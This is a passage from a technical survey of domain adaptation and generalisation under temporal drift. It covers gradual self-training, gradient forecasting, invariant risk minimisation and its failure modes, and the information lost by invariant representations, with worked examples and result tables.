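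A population can also change gradually while its new members differ sharply from earlier ones. If a new hairstyle spreads slowly from 1 per cent of students to 50, the first students who wear it look unlike anyone in the earlier portraits. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change by slowly mixing in images from the target domain, and gradual self-training did not help.

### Versions from 2025

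Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, make each step smoother by training on pseudo-labelled data from two neighbouring periods at once and shifting the weight from the older to the newer in equal increments. Their method, STDW, also refreshes the pseudo-labels batch by batch, so later batches benefit from a better classifier. The table gives percentage accuracy. Cover Type is a forestry data set ordered by distance from water, so its domains aren't periods.

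| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, in one jump | 44.2 | 73.8 | 65.2 |
| Deep CORAL, in one jump | 49.6 | 71.9 | 66.8 |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 | 82.6 | 73.5 |
| Best other gradual method | 87.5 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| STDW | 97.6 | 87.1 | 74.2 |

Gradual methods clearly beat one-step alignment here, but STDW's advantage on natural data is small and somewhat uncertain. *GDO* (Wang and Huang, 2025), an earlier version of the method by two of the same researchers, reports the same scores as the STDW paper on rotated digits and Cover Type, but a different score, 86.1, on the portraits. The STDW paper's detailed results also peak at 86.1, which would only tie with the best other method. Its text gives a lead of 4.3 points on Cover Type, but its table shows 0.7.

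Intermediate periods also help STDW less on the portraits than on the rotated digits. With only the source and target, STDW scores between 83.7 and 85.1 per cent on the portraits, depending on the number of weighting steps. Adding four intermediate periods raises the score to between 85.3 and 86.1 per cent. On the digits, it raises the score from at most 83.6 per cent to about 97. Wang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs good intermediate data and smooth change. The basic procedure is still in use, and *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) also describes alternating between pseudo-labelling and retraining.

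### Forecasting the next gradient

With a stream of labels, the learner can do more than follow the drift. *Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* compares its method, FGD, with *batch update*, the common practice of training on the last few days of data. It measures both by *local regret*:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert\nabla r_t(\theta_t)\rVert^2$$

where $r_t$ is the loss on day $t$ and $\theta_t$ are the parameters chosen before that day. A gradient of zero means that no small adjustment would noticeably have lowered the day's loss. This is a more modest standard than regret against the best predictor, which nobody can compute for a deep network.

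The analysis scores the model on its average loss over a window of $w$ days ending on day $t$:

1. Batch update trains on days $t-w$ to $t-1$ until the average gradient is no larger than $\delta$.
2. The scoring window runs from day $t-w+1$ to day $t$, so it drops the oldest training day and adds the new one.
3. The average gradients over the two windows therefore differ by exactly $(\nabla r_t - \nabla r_{t-w})/w$.

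It follows that the local regret is at most

$$2\delta^2 + \frac{2}{w^2}V_w$$

where $V_w$ is the average over all days of the largest squared difference between $\nabla r_t$ and $\nabla r_{t-w}$. The first part is optimisation error, which more training reduces. The second is a variation term, which measures how much the data changed and remains however long the model trains. The factor $1/w^2$ is less reassuring than it looks, because a longer window consists mostly of days the model has already seen.

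Batch update in effect forecasts that tomorrow's gradient will equal the one from $w$ days before. This forecast is good if the data repeat every $w$ days, but odd otherwise. Batch update's guarantee is the best possible only in the worst case, when the future is unrelated to the past. If the drift is gradual, a better forecast lowers the bound, because the forecast's average squared error replaces $V_w$ in it.

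FGD learns this forecast from its own mistakes:

1. Deploy the model for a day and collect the labelled data.
2. Compare the gradient forecast for that day with the actual one, at parameter values the model passed through in its last round of training, and adjust the forecasting network.
3. Summarise the inputs of each of the last $b$ days, and let the forecasting network turn these summaries into one weight per day.
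4. Add up the gradients of those days with these weights, and train the model on the result as if it were tomorrow's gradient.

The weights determine what kind of drift FGD can anticipate. The theory assumes that they are positive and add up to 1. In the earlier example, where the best values were 1, 3 and 5, the forecast gradient is then zero at a weighted average of these values, which can't exceed 5. Continuing the trend to 7 would take a weight of 2 on the latest day and −1 on the day before. Under the theory's restriction, FGD learns which past days resemble tomorrow but can't continue a trend beyond them. The practical version can drop this restriction.

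Learning the weights also takes many rounds. After $T$ rounds, the theoretical error bound includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{(\log b)/T}$. For $b = 3$, this square root is 0.33 after ten rounds and 0.03 after a thousand. A website that updates daily accumulates rounds much faster than a school that takes portraits once a year.

The paper tested FGD on two advertising datasets, CriteoTB (24 days) and Avazu (11 days). The table gives the area under the ROC curve, times 100, for a standard click-prediction model over the last eight days.

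| Data | Days used for each update | Batch update | FGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriteoTB | 2 | 62.7 | 65.2 |
| CriteoTB | 3 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| CriteoTB | 5 | 66.2 | 69.0 |
| Avazu | 2 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Avazu | 3 | 74.2 | 74.2 |

On CriteoTB, FGD gains between 2.5 and 3.7 points and takes about 15 per cent more training time. On Avazu it gains less than 0.1, which the paper suggests may be because the days there differ less. Extending batch update from two days to five gains 3.5 points on CriteoTB, so using more past data helps about as much as forecasting does. Eight days of data are also too few to show much about drift over months.

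### When a few target labels don't help

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, give a reason to doubt that a little feedback always goes a long way. Their motivation is to build diagnostic tools for rural populations with little data, using data from large hospitals. The setting is as follows:

- The learner can draw labelled examples from $k$ source domains. An adversary may choose these domains and the target, and nothing has to connect them.
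- The learner has a set of candidate classifiers. At least one of them has an error of at most $\alpha$ in every source domain.
- The *benchmark set* contains all candidates whose error is at most $\beta$ in every source domain, where $\beta > \alpha$.
- With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's error on the target must not exceed that of the worst classifier in the benchmark set by more than $\varepsilon$.

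Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the candidates, which is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Without target data, the hardest sets of candidates require, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\,k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

labelled source examples. Dwork and colleagues then give the learner some labelled examples from the target as well. In the worst case, the number of source examples needed stays the same, up to a constant factor, until the number of target examples reaches the order of

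$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

That many target examples are enough to learn without any source data. If the benchmark classifiers make no errors on the target, the threshold falls to the order of $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, which is also enough without source data. With $d = 100$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two thresholds are about 10,300 and 1,030 examples, ignoring constants.

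In the hard cases used to prove the original bound, one hidden candidate does well in every source domain, and each of the others has slightly too high an error in just one. The learner has to search every domain to rule out the others. A few target labels don't shorten this search much, because a candidate with a target error of 10 per cent gets only one label in ten wrong.

Ten labels were enough in the fading-cue example because only two possibilities remained. A learner with a huge set of candidates and too little source data has far more to rule out. The theorem shows that a small target sample can't generally replace missing source data, but such a sample may still be useful once past data have narrowed the choice.

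The benchmark is also easy to meet. Suppose it includes every rule with an error of at most 25 per cent in the first three periods of the fading-cue example. "Follow A" and "follow B" both qualify, so if B is right only 20 per cent of the time in period 16, the guarantee allows an error of at least 80 per cent. Ten labels would almost always show that following A is better, but the theorem doesn't reflect this improvement.

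### Late labels and malware

Many operators use *drift-triggered retraining*, in which they retrain when a monitored figure crosses a threshold. The figure can be based on the inputs, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell this week's inputs from last month's. Monitoring the inputs gives an early warning, but it can trigger retraining after harmless changes and miss a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs. Monitoring the model's errors avoids both problems but requires labels.

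Malware detection shows what happens when those labels are late. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of malicious programs when its newest training data are current, and one percentage point more for every week the data age. The operator retrains it when the measured miss rate reaches 8 per cent. With immediate labels, the miss rate stays between 2 and 8 per cent. If analysts take four weeks to confirm which programs are malicious, the operator measures 8 per cent only when the true rate has reached 12 per cent. The retrained detector then starts at 6 per cent, because its newest labelled programs are four weeks old.

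Retraining more often can't remove this delay. An operator whose labels arrive four weeks late is always predicting four weeks beyond the last labelled example. This is temporal domain generalisation with a short horizon, except that the operator also has unlabelled inputs from those four weeks.

Pseudo-labels might help a model adapt to the new period. *ADAPT* (2025) applies them to malware detection and cites Kumar and colleagues' theorem in support. But the theorem assumes that the share of malicious programs stays constant and that each class shifts only slightly, and a wave of attacks with a new kind of malware would probably violate both conditions. If the detector classifies the new malware as harmless, self-training reinforces the error. Another possible response is to build detectors on features that attackers can't easily change.

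### Rare outcomes, expert labels and irreversible failures

Some labels arrive too slowly to be useful. If a complication affects one patient in 1,000, a clinic that treats 500 patients a month needs more than sixteen years to see a hundred cases, and by then the early cases may no longer be representative. Other labels never arrive, as when a bank refuses a loan and so can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

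Expert labels may be available but take too long to collect. If a specialist needs ten minutes per scan, the smaller of the two thresholds above, 1,030 labels, would take about 170 hours of work, and continued drift would require new labels later. Kumar and colleagues turned to unlabelled data because repeatedly collecting large labelled sets can be impractical.

Feedback also comes too late when the first failure does irreversible damage. In the repeated game, a mistake in the first of 1,000 rounds hardly affects the average, and the learner has 999 more rounds to improve. A model that controls when a chemical plant shuts down may not get a second round, so the operator has to choose the model using only past data.

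## Whether past domains reveal what will hold in a new one

An operator with only past data and a single attempt has to find the stable features in that data. The two-futures argument rules out any guarantee when the future is unrestricted, so advocates of invariance assume that some features keep the same relationship to the label in every domain, past and future. Even if they are right, the past domains may not be enough to distinguish those features from the rest.

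### How many domains IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by the three researchers who analysed the repeated game, answers this question for a simple kind of data. Each example in domain $e$ arises as follows:

1. Draw a label $y$, either 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every domain.
2. Draw $d_c$ stable features from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, the same in every domain.
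3. Draw $d_e$ changing features from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, which both depend on the domain.
4. Mix all the features into an input $x$ without losing information.

Suppose the learner has unlimited data from $E$ training domains, and let $d_e$ be the number of changing features. If the mixing and the representation are both linear, and the domains differ enough, the IRM solution does not use the changing features whenever $E > d_e$. If $E \le d_e$, some representation that uses changing features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the ideal invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over that predictor.

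An example with two changing cues shows why. Suppose one hairstyle goes out of fashion as another comes in. The table gives each cue's mean for label 1, and the means for label −1 have the opposite sign. Each cue has variance 1.

| Year | Old hairstyle | New hairstyle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the learner has only years 1 and 3, neither cue is stable, but their sum has the same link to the label in both years. A third feature, with average 1 and variance 1, is truly stable and predicts the label correctly 84 per cent of the time alone. Adding the sum raises accuracy to 96 per cent in both years, with the same best weights in each. IRM therefore uses all three features, and a linear classifier trained on the pooled data learns the same predictor. Its accuracy falls to 72 per cent if both cues later lose their link to the label, and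 to 28 per cent if both reverse to an average of −1 each.

A third domain in which the sum had a different average would expose the problem. Each new domain can rule out one more combination of this kind, which is why IRM needs more domains than there are changing features. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a stricter requirement is sufficient for linear models. With ten inputs, five of them stable, their formula requires eight domains rather than six.

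The paper tested the threshold in a simulation with three stable and six changing features. The stable features alone gave 71.9 per cent accuracy, and the changing ones allowed 99.8 per cent when nothing shifted. With up to five training domains, IRM did about as well as pooled training, and both failed badly when the changing features reversed. With seven or more domains, IRM did far better under the reversal, and it occasionally succeeded with six. However, training was unstable and often collapsed to the pooled solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

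### Do consecutive years count as separate domains?

The requirement that the domains "differ enough" matters a great deal for temporal data. Roughly, the averages of the changing features must not all lie on one line if there are two such features, in one plane if there are three, and so on. Year 2 in the table lies exactly halfway between years 1 and 3, so its sum is also 2. Adding it to the other two years gives the learner no new information, and neither would adding a hundred more years along the same line.

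The paper calls this condition mild because domains with randomly drawn averages satisfy it with probability 1, but consecutive years aren't random draws. The paper doesn't discuss temporal drift, but its theorem suggests that a long run of steadily drifting years may be little more informative than two domains. A slight departure from steady drift doesn't help much in practice. If the new hairstyle averaged 1.05 in year 2 instead of 1, the sum would be 2.05, and detecting the difference reliably would take several thousand portraits per year. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem because it assumes unlimited data.

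But the sum stays useful as long as the drift continues in the same direction. In year 4 the two cues would average −1 and 3, which still sum to 2. So IRM might do well on a steady trend without identifying the truly stable feature, and fail only when the trend turns. If so, it depends on much the same assumption as forecasting does.

More domains can be needed when noise levels differ between them. Suppose there is one changing feature, with average 1 and variance 1 in one domain and average 1.5 and variance 2 in another, plus the same stable feature as before. Two domains should be enough for one changing feature, but the score $2.41\,z_c + z_e$, where $z_c$ is the stable feature and $z_e$ the changing one, has the same relationship to the label in both. It is right 90 per cent of the time in one domain and 92 per cent in the other, so IRM selects it over the stable feature. The theorem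 excludes this case through a further condition on the variances. However, a short calculation shows that this condition can never hold with exactly $d_e + 1$ domains, so $d_e + 2$ seem to be needed when noise levels differ.

### A predictor that only looks invariant

Neural networks aren't linear, and for them no fixed number of domains is enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves this by constructing a deceptive predictor:

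1. In the space of changing features, draw a ball around the average of each class in each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the stable features.
3. Everywhere else, use all the features, as pooled training would.

On the training domains this predictor is almost identical to the ideal invariant one, and its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of changing features grows. The objective therefore gives almost no reason to reject it. In a domain far from the training domains, nearly all examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as the pooled one. If the changing features' relationship with the label has also reversed strongly enough, its error is close to 97.5 per cent or higher. The same argument applies to V-REx and similar penalties.

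With 100 changing features of variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its class average. Fewer than one training example in 100,000 lies outside a ball of radius 14 around that average. If the average of every changing feature shifts by 2, new examples lie about 22 units from the old average, outside the ball.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them, but neighbouring years usually overlap a lot. Gradual drift would also delay the failure. If each average moves by 0.3 per year, next year's examples are only about 10.4 units from the latest average, and most examples would not fall outside the ball until about the fourth year. The result is therefore more worrying for a model that has to last a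 decade than for one replaced every year.

The failure would not occur if the training domains roughly covered all possible domains. But the paper argues that pooled training or GroupDRO should then do just as well as IRM.

### Where IRMv1 and IRM part

These theorems concern cases where the training domains are too few or too similar. Kamath and colleagues found a case in which IRMv1 fails however many similar domains it is trained on, because its scalar test for invariance is too weak. They used the colour-and-shape problem with different numbers. Shape matches the label in 90 per cent of cases in every domain. Colour matches it in 80 per cent of cases in one training domain, 75 per cent in the other and only 10 per cent in the test domain.

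"Scalar IRM" in the table means IRM with a single number as the classifier, which IRMv1 becomes as its penalty weight grows. The outputs are for the label that the shape suggests, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Output when cues agree | Output when cues conflict | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
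| Scalar IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM relies on colour more than pooled training does, and its test loss is twice that of full IRM. All three predictors choose the label that shape suggests, so they are equally accurate but differ in confidence.

The scalar test misses the problem because two errors cancel. In the first training domain, the ideal output is 0.95 when the cues agree and 0.38 when they conflict. Scalar IRM is slightly too confident in one case and too cautious in the other, and multiplying all its outputs by the same number can't fix both. The slope at $w = 1$ is zero in this domain, in the test domain (where the ideal outputs are 0 and 0.98), and for every other reliability of colour. Adding domains helps only if colour is wrong between about 29 and 71 per cent of the time on average across the training domains.

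When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of Coloured MNIST with these numbers, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 had about the same test loss as pooled training. When settings were chosen on the training domains, both did about as badly as a model that always outputs zero.

Small samples can also make scalar IRM fail. In a version with three training domains, full and scalar IRM both find the right predictor given the exact distributions. Changing the cues' reliabilities by at most half a percentage point, as ordinary sampling error might, makes scalar IRM return a useless predictor that is always zero. A soft penalty tolerates such errors, but nobody has a principled way to set its weight.

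### Choosing between two stable predictors

Full IRM can also choose the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues constructed data with two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. For any value of either feature, the average label is always 0.3 times that value. Each feature's link to the label is therefore stable, but no invariant predictor can use the two features together.

A feature is uninformative when its value is 0. The first feature is 0 in a third of cases in every domain, but the second feature's share of zeros varies between domains. If that share was below a third in all the past domains, IRM picks the second feature because its training loss is lower. If nearly all the second feature's values later become 0, the loss rises towards 0.5, the loss of a model with no information, whereas with the first feature it would have stayed at 0.47. The gap is small in this example,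 but the same thing could happen with a blood test that doctors gradually stop ordering. The results would still mean the same thing, but a model that depends on them would have them for fewer and fewer patients.

### When a stable link stays stable

Kamath and colleagues also asked when a link that is stable across some domains must be stable across all of them. They let the domains vary along a path, where one number (here, the date) gives each domain's position. Continuity of the path alone does not guarantee that the link stays stable. They construct a continuous path on which a learner who knows every domain in the first quarter still can't identify the predictors that are invariant along the whole path, because the path changes direction later.

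Past domains reveal much more if the path is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, as with a polynomial or a sine wave. With finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two domains on such a path are enough for full IRM to identify every predictor that is invariant along the whole path. This is because the average label for a given value of $Z$ also changes analytically with the date, so unless it is constant, it has practically no chance of being exactly equal at two randomly chosen dates. For scalar IRM, the proof requires a continuous stretch of dates.

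This is the strongest theoretical support for learning about the future from a few past years. But it is doubtful that real drift is analytic. One would expect a new law or a pandemic to change a link that had been constant for ten years, and an analytic link can't start to change after staying exactly constant. It can start to change after staying almost constant, which is indistinguishable from exactly constant with finite data.

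### Adding an information bottleneck

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accept that IRM can fail but argue that adding a term to its objective fixes an important class of failures. They consider data in which the stable features contain all the information the input has about the label. Most human-labelled photographs are like this, because people label a cow "cow" whatever the background.

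Suppose shape is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and background is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A model adds 0.9 times the background to the shape and outputs "cow" if the total is above 0.95. It correctly classifies cows on sand (1) and camels on grass (0.9), so it makes no errors in any training domain, however often background and shape agree. Adding more domains with only grass and sand cannot reveal that the model relies on the background. But if snow has the value −1, a cow on snow scores 0.1, and the model calls it a camel.

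An *information bottleneck* favours the representation that keeps the least information while still predicting well. If background matches shape in 90 per cent of cases, the two together carry about 1.47 bits and shape alone carries 1 bit. Both representations allow perfect predictions, so the bottleneck selects shape alone. Ahuja and colleagues add this preference to the IRMv1 objective as a third term, $\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$, which penalises variance in the network's output.

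The bottleneck alone doesn't always exclude changing features. Suppose the label depends on two stable features and some noise, while a single changing feature predicts the label more accurately than the stable ones do. The changing feature carries less information than the two stable ones together, so the bottleneck would select it, and only the invariance penalty rules it out.

For linear classification, they prove that the combination finds the best worst-case predictor under these conditions:

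- In the new domain, the stable features take only values that they also took in training. This is called *support overlap*.
- The stable features have a limited range in training and leave a gap between the two classes.
- In training, the changing features are a linear function of the stable ones plus bounded noise.

The changing features may take entirely new values, like the snow, and under the same conditions pooled training and plain IRM fail.

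Classifiers are hard to generalise to new domains without support overlap. If there is a gap between the classes, more than one boundary can separate them, and these boundaries classify some inputs that never occurred in training differently. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can then guarantee the lowest possible worst-case error. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because a line fitted in one region also determines the values everywhere else.

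Support overlap can fail under temporal drift even when the rule linking features to outcomes does not change, because the features themselves may follow a trend. For example, age may predict readmission by a fixed rule, but next year's patients may be older than any in the data.

The table gives their percentage accuracies on the unseen domain. In the noise-free version of Coloured MNIST, the labels follow the digit exactly. Terra Incognita and COCO are sets of photographs.

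| Data | Pooled | Pooled with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, noise-free | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured MNIST, original | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The results on both versions of Coloured MNIST fit the theory well, but on both sets of photographs the bottleneck does better without the IRM penalty. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the two for people who don't know which kind of data they have, and suggest that better tuning would help on COCO. That suggestion helps little without target data. Ahuja and colleagues followed the tuning procedure of the original Coloured MNIST experiment, which Kamath and colleagues report used test-set accuracy to choose IRM's settings.

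### How many domains suffice if they are random?

All these results concern particular methods or kinds of data. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study the problem more generally, assuming only that some candidate rule has reasonably low error in every domain, and that the training domains are independent random draws from the same population as future ones. The learner succeeds if its error stays below a threshold $\tau$ in all but a small share $\gamma$ of that population.

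Their answer depends on a quantity called the *domain shattering dimension*. Take a threshold of 0.3 and a margin of 0.1, so that an error below 0.2 counts as low and one above 0.3 as high. Suppose there are four candidate rules and two domains:

| Rule | Error in domain 1 | Error in domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Every combination of low and high occurs, so the candidate rules *shatter* these two domains. A learner who has seen only domain 1 can't distinguish rule a from rule b, although only rule a also works in domain 2. The dimension is the size of the largest set of domains that the rules shatter. Shattering $d$ domains takes at least $2^d$ rules, so a thousand rules can't have a dimension above 9. If the domains are similar enough, the dimension is 1 however many rules there are.

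Dwork and colleagues analyse the learner that picks the rule with the lowest error in its worst training domain. After $n$ domains, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the population in which this rule's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

They also prove that in the hardest cases no algorithm can reduce the share of bad domains below the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/n$. If $d = 2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and we ignore constants, reducing that share to a tenth takes about 50 domains by the lower bound and about 1,000 by the upper bound, and few temporal data sets have even 50 periods.

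Pooled training can fail under their criterion. If one rule has an error of 0.3 in every domain and another has an error of 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest, pooled training picks the second because its average error is only 0.25. This supports a worst-case objective only if one prefers an error of 0.3 everywhere to an even chance of 0 or 0.5.

The assumption that training domains are drawn at random is the main obstacle for temporal data. In the fading-cue example, cue A is right 75 per cent of the time, and cue B falls below that from period 6 onwards. If the learner's three training periods were drawn at random from periods 1 to 16, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one came from period 6 or later. The data would then show that B can be worse than A, and the learner would rely on A. But the training data come from the three earliest periods, where B is always better,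 so they don't reveal that B will later become worse.

### How much depends on the order

Yang and colleagues study a noise-free setting in which labelled inputs arrive in stages, in a fixed order rather than by random draw. This order can be chronological, provided that the labelling rule never changes.

The weakest of several possible guarantees is that the learner eventually settles on the correct rule. This is possible exactly when the candidate rules can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. The learner outputs the first rule on the list that fits all the data so far. Every wrong rule ahead of the correct one eventually makes a mistake, and once all of them have, the output stays correct. But the learner may never be able to tell that it has reached this point, because later rules can still fit the data equally well.

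A stronger guarantee would set a fixed number of labels after which the learner has the right rule, whichever candidate is true. For a given order of inputs, this is possible exactly when the number of candidates is finite. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers, and the candidates are "always 0", "1 only for the number 5" and "1 only for the number 1,001". In increasing order, the learner needs 1,001 labels to separate all three. If the order starts with 5 and 1,001, two labels are enough.

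The number of stages therefore depends on the order as well as on the candidates. Someone collecting data from hospitals can visit an unusual one early, but years come in a fixed order, and the informative one may be the equivalent of 1,001.

### Where the error arises in a new domain

When a model fails in a new domain, its test error alone doesn't show what went wrong. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* separates the possible causes by measuring four errors, all on the features from the same trained representation:

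- **Underfitting:** the model's error on the training domains. It is high if, for example, an invariance penalty was so strong that the network learned nothing useful.
- **Inseparable test features:** the lowest error that any allowed classifier could reach on the features of the test domains.
- **Misalignment:** the test error of the best single classifier for the training and test domains together.
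- **Wrong classifier:** the actual test error of the trained model.

Suppose these errors are 2, 5, 12 and 30 per cent. The model has learned its training domains, and its features would allow an error of 5 per cent in the new domain. A classifier that also has to work in the old domains could reach 12 per cent. Most of the 30 per cent error therefore comes from the choice of classifier, so looking for a better representation would be a mistake. Measuring the last three errors requires labels from the new domain, so this diagnosis is possible only afterwards.

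The paper measures invariance similarly, by training a classifier to guess the domain from the features. The main cause varied with the method, the data set, the strength of the penalty and even the length of training, but two patterns stood out. On Coloured MNIST, most methods made the training domains indistinguishable without achieving the same for the unseen domain, a failure that the theorems about IRM would lead one to expect. Models whose features were more invariant on unseen domains also tended to have lower errors.

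The other pattern appeared on Camelyon-17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, used to test tumour detection. The invariance did extend to unseen hospitals, but the features of their images became less useful for finding tumours, which limited accuracy.

When the researchers kept the representation fixed and changed only the classifier, accuracy on unseen domains improved significantly, even with the most basic training methods. They conclude that domain-invariant representations are neither necessary nor sufficient, and suggest learning a rich representation and concentrating on the classifier. This is promising because a classifier has far fewer parameters to determine than the network below it. But past data must still be enough to identify the right classifier, and the hairstyle example shows that they may not be, even when the features are known exactly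 and the classifier is linear.

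## What is lost when changing features are removed

The features that keep their link to the label may be too weak to predict it well, even if an operator knows for certain which ones they are. The features that change may carry most of the information, and how much is lost by removing them depends on how the data change and on the kind of invariance that training enforces.

### When the share of positives changes

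Suppose a hospital readmits 20 per cent of its patients in one period and 50 per cent in another, and training has given the features $Z$ the same distribution in both periods. A classifier that receives only $Z$ then predicts readmission for the same share $p$ of patients in both.

1. In the first period, 20 per cent of patients return. Even if the predictions overlap with the true cases as much as possible, the error rate is at least $|p - 0.2|$.
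2. In the second period, it is at least $|p - 0.5|$ for the same reason.
3. Whatever the value of $p$, these two distances add up to at least 0.3.

The two error rates therefore sum to at least 30 percentage points, so a classifier that makes no errors in the first period gets at least 30 per cent of cases wrong in the second. This holds even if the raw inputs include a blood test that identifies every returning patient, because perfect alignment must discard some of the information in the test result. Imperfect alignment lowers this minimum to 20 points if the classifier's share of positive predictions can differ by 10 points between the periods.

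Class-conditional alignment avoids this loss because it lets the overall distribution of the representation $Z$ change with the label rate. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) could also keep the blood test, because each result means the same thing in both periods.

### Two general bounds

Zhao and colleagues, whose example of sliding domains showed how alignment can swap the classes, proved a more general version in 2019. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the labels in the two domains are at least as far apart as the features, then

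$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are a classifier's errors in the source and target, $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ stand for the distributions of labels there, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ for those of the features. The proof has three steps:

1. A classifier can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so its predictions in the two domains are no further apart than the features.
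2. In each domain, the distance between the predictions and the true labels is at most the square root of the error.
3. Going from the source labels to the target labels by way of the two sets of predictions gives $d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T) \le d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$, and the bound follows by algebra.

For label rates of 20 and 50 per cent and perfectly aligned features, the bound is only 3.7 points, much weaker than the 30 points from counting. In the sliding example, the label rates are equal and the features match, so the bound is zero even though the two errors sum to 100 per cent. The bound still holds if each domain has its own feature extractor, as long as both share one classifier, so training a separate extractor for every year doesn't avoid the loss.

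Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on three sets of digit images with different proportions of each label. Its accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while its accuracy on the source kept rising. This fits the theory, although overtraining can also reduce target accuracy for other reasons. Without target labels, an operator couldn't tell when to stop training.

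Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated exactly how much information about the label can survive. Let $A$ be the domain that an example comes from, and suppose the inputs determine both $A$ and the label $Y$. For two domains and two labels, they proved that

$$\max_{Z \text{ independent of } A} I(Y;Z) \;=\; H(Y) - \Delta\, H(A)$$

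Here $I(Y;Z)$ is the information that $Z$ gives about the label, in bits, and $H(Y)$ is the information needed to know the label exactly. $H(A)$ is the information needed to know the domain, which is 1 bit if the two domains are equally large. $\Delta$ is the difference between their label rates. The lost amount, $\Delta H(A)$, is also the lowest average cross-entropy that any classifier on $Z$ can reach.

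For the hospital, $\Delta$ is 0.3 and $H(Y)$ is 0.93 bits, so perfect alignment loses 0.3 of the 0.93 bits. The best aligned representation divides the patients into three groups:

| Group | Share of patients in each period | Return in first period | Return in second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | all | all |
| 2 | 50% | none | none |
| 3 | 30% | none | all |

A classifier whose only input is the group can't classify the third group correctly in both periods. If the date were also an input, the classifier would make no errors in these two periods, but it would still have no basis for a prediction about the third group in a new period.

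The 2022 bound averages over the training domains in proportion to their size. If one of the two periods supplied 1 per cent of the data, the loss would fall from 0.3 to about 0.02 bits, because the model could make nearly all its errors in that period. The lower loss offers little reassurance if the smaller period is also the most recent.

### A rule that turns

Both bounds are zero if the label rate never changes, but invariance can still reduce accuracy. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle, and a line through the centre divides those labelled 1 from those labelled −1. The line turns by 18 degrees per period. Its normal, which points to the middle of the half labelled 1, is at 0, 18, 36, 54 and 72 degrees in the five training periods.

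Only the labelling rule changes between periods. The inputs keep the same distribution, and half are labelled positive in every period, so aligning the raw inputs corrects nothing. Two boundary lines whose normals differ by $\theta$ degrees give different labels to a fraction $\theta/180$ of the circle, so each 18-degree step reverses 10 per cent of the labels.

| Model | Direction of normal | Error in period 6 | Error in period 10 |
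|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 36° | 30% | 70% |
| Last period's model | 72° | 10% | 50% |
| Exact IRM, linear features | none (constant prediction) | 50% | 50% |
| Steady extrapolation | 90°, then 162° | 0% | 0% |

The 2019 paper gives an upper bound on the target error, which is the sum of the source error, the distance between the two domains' inputs, and the rate at which their labelling rules disagree. For the last period's model in period 6, the first two terms are zero and the third is 10 per cent, which equals the error in the table. The disagreement between labelling rules therefore accounts for all of the error, but alignment is designed to lower only the distance between the inputs.

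To see why IRM ends up with a constant, take squared loss and let $\theta_t$ be the angle of the normal in period $t$.

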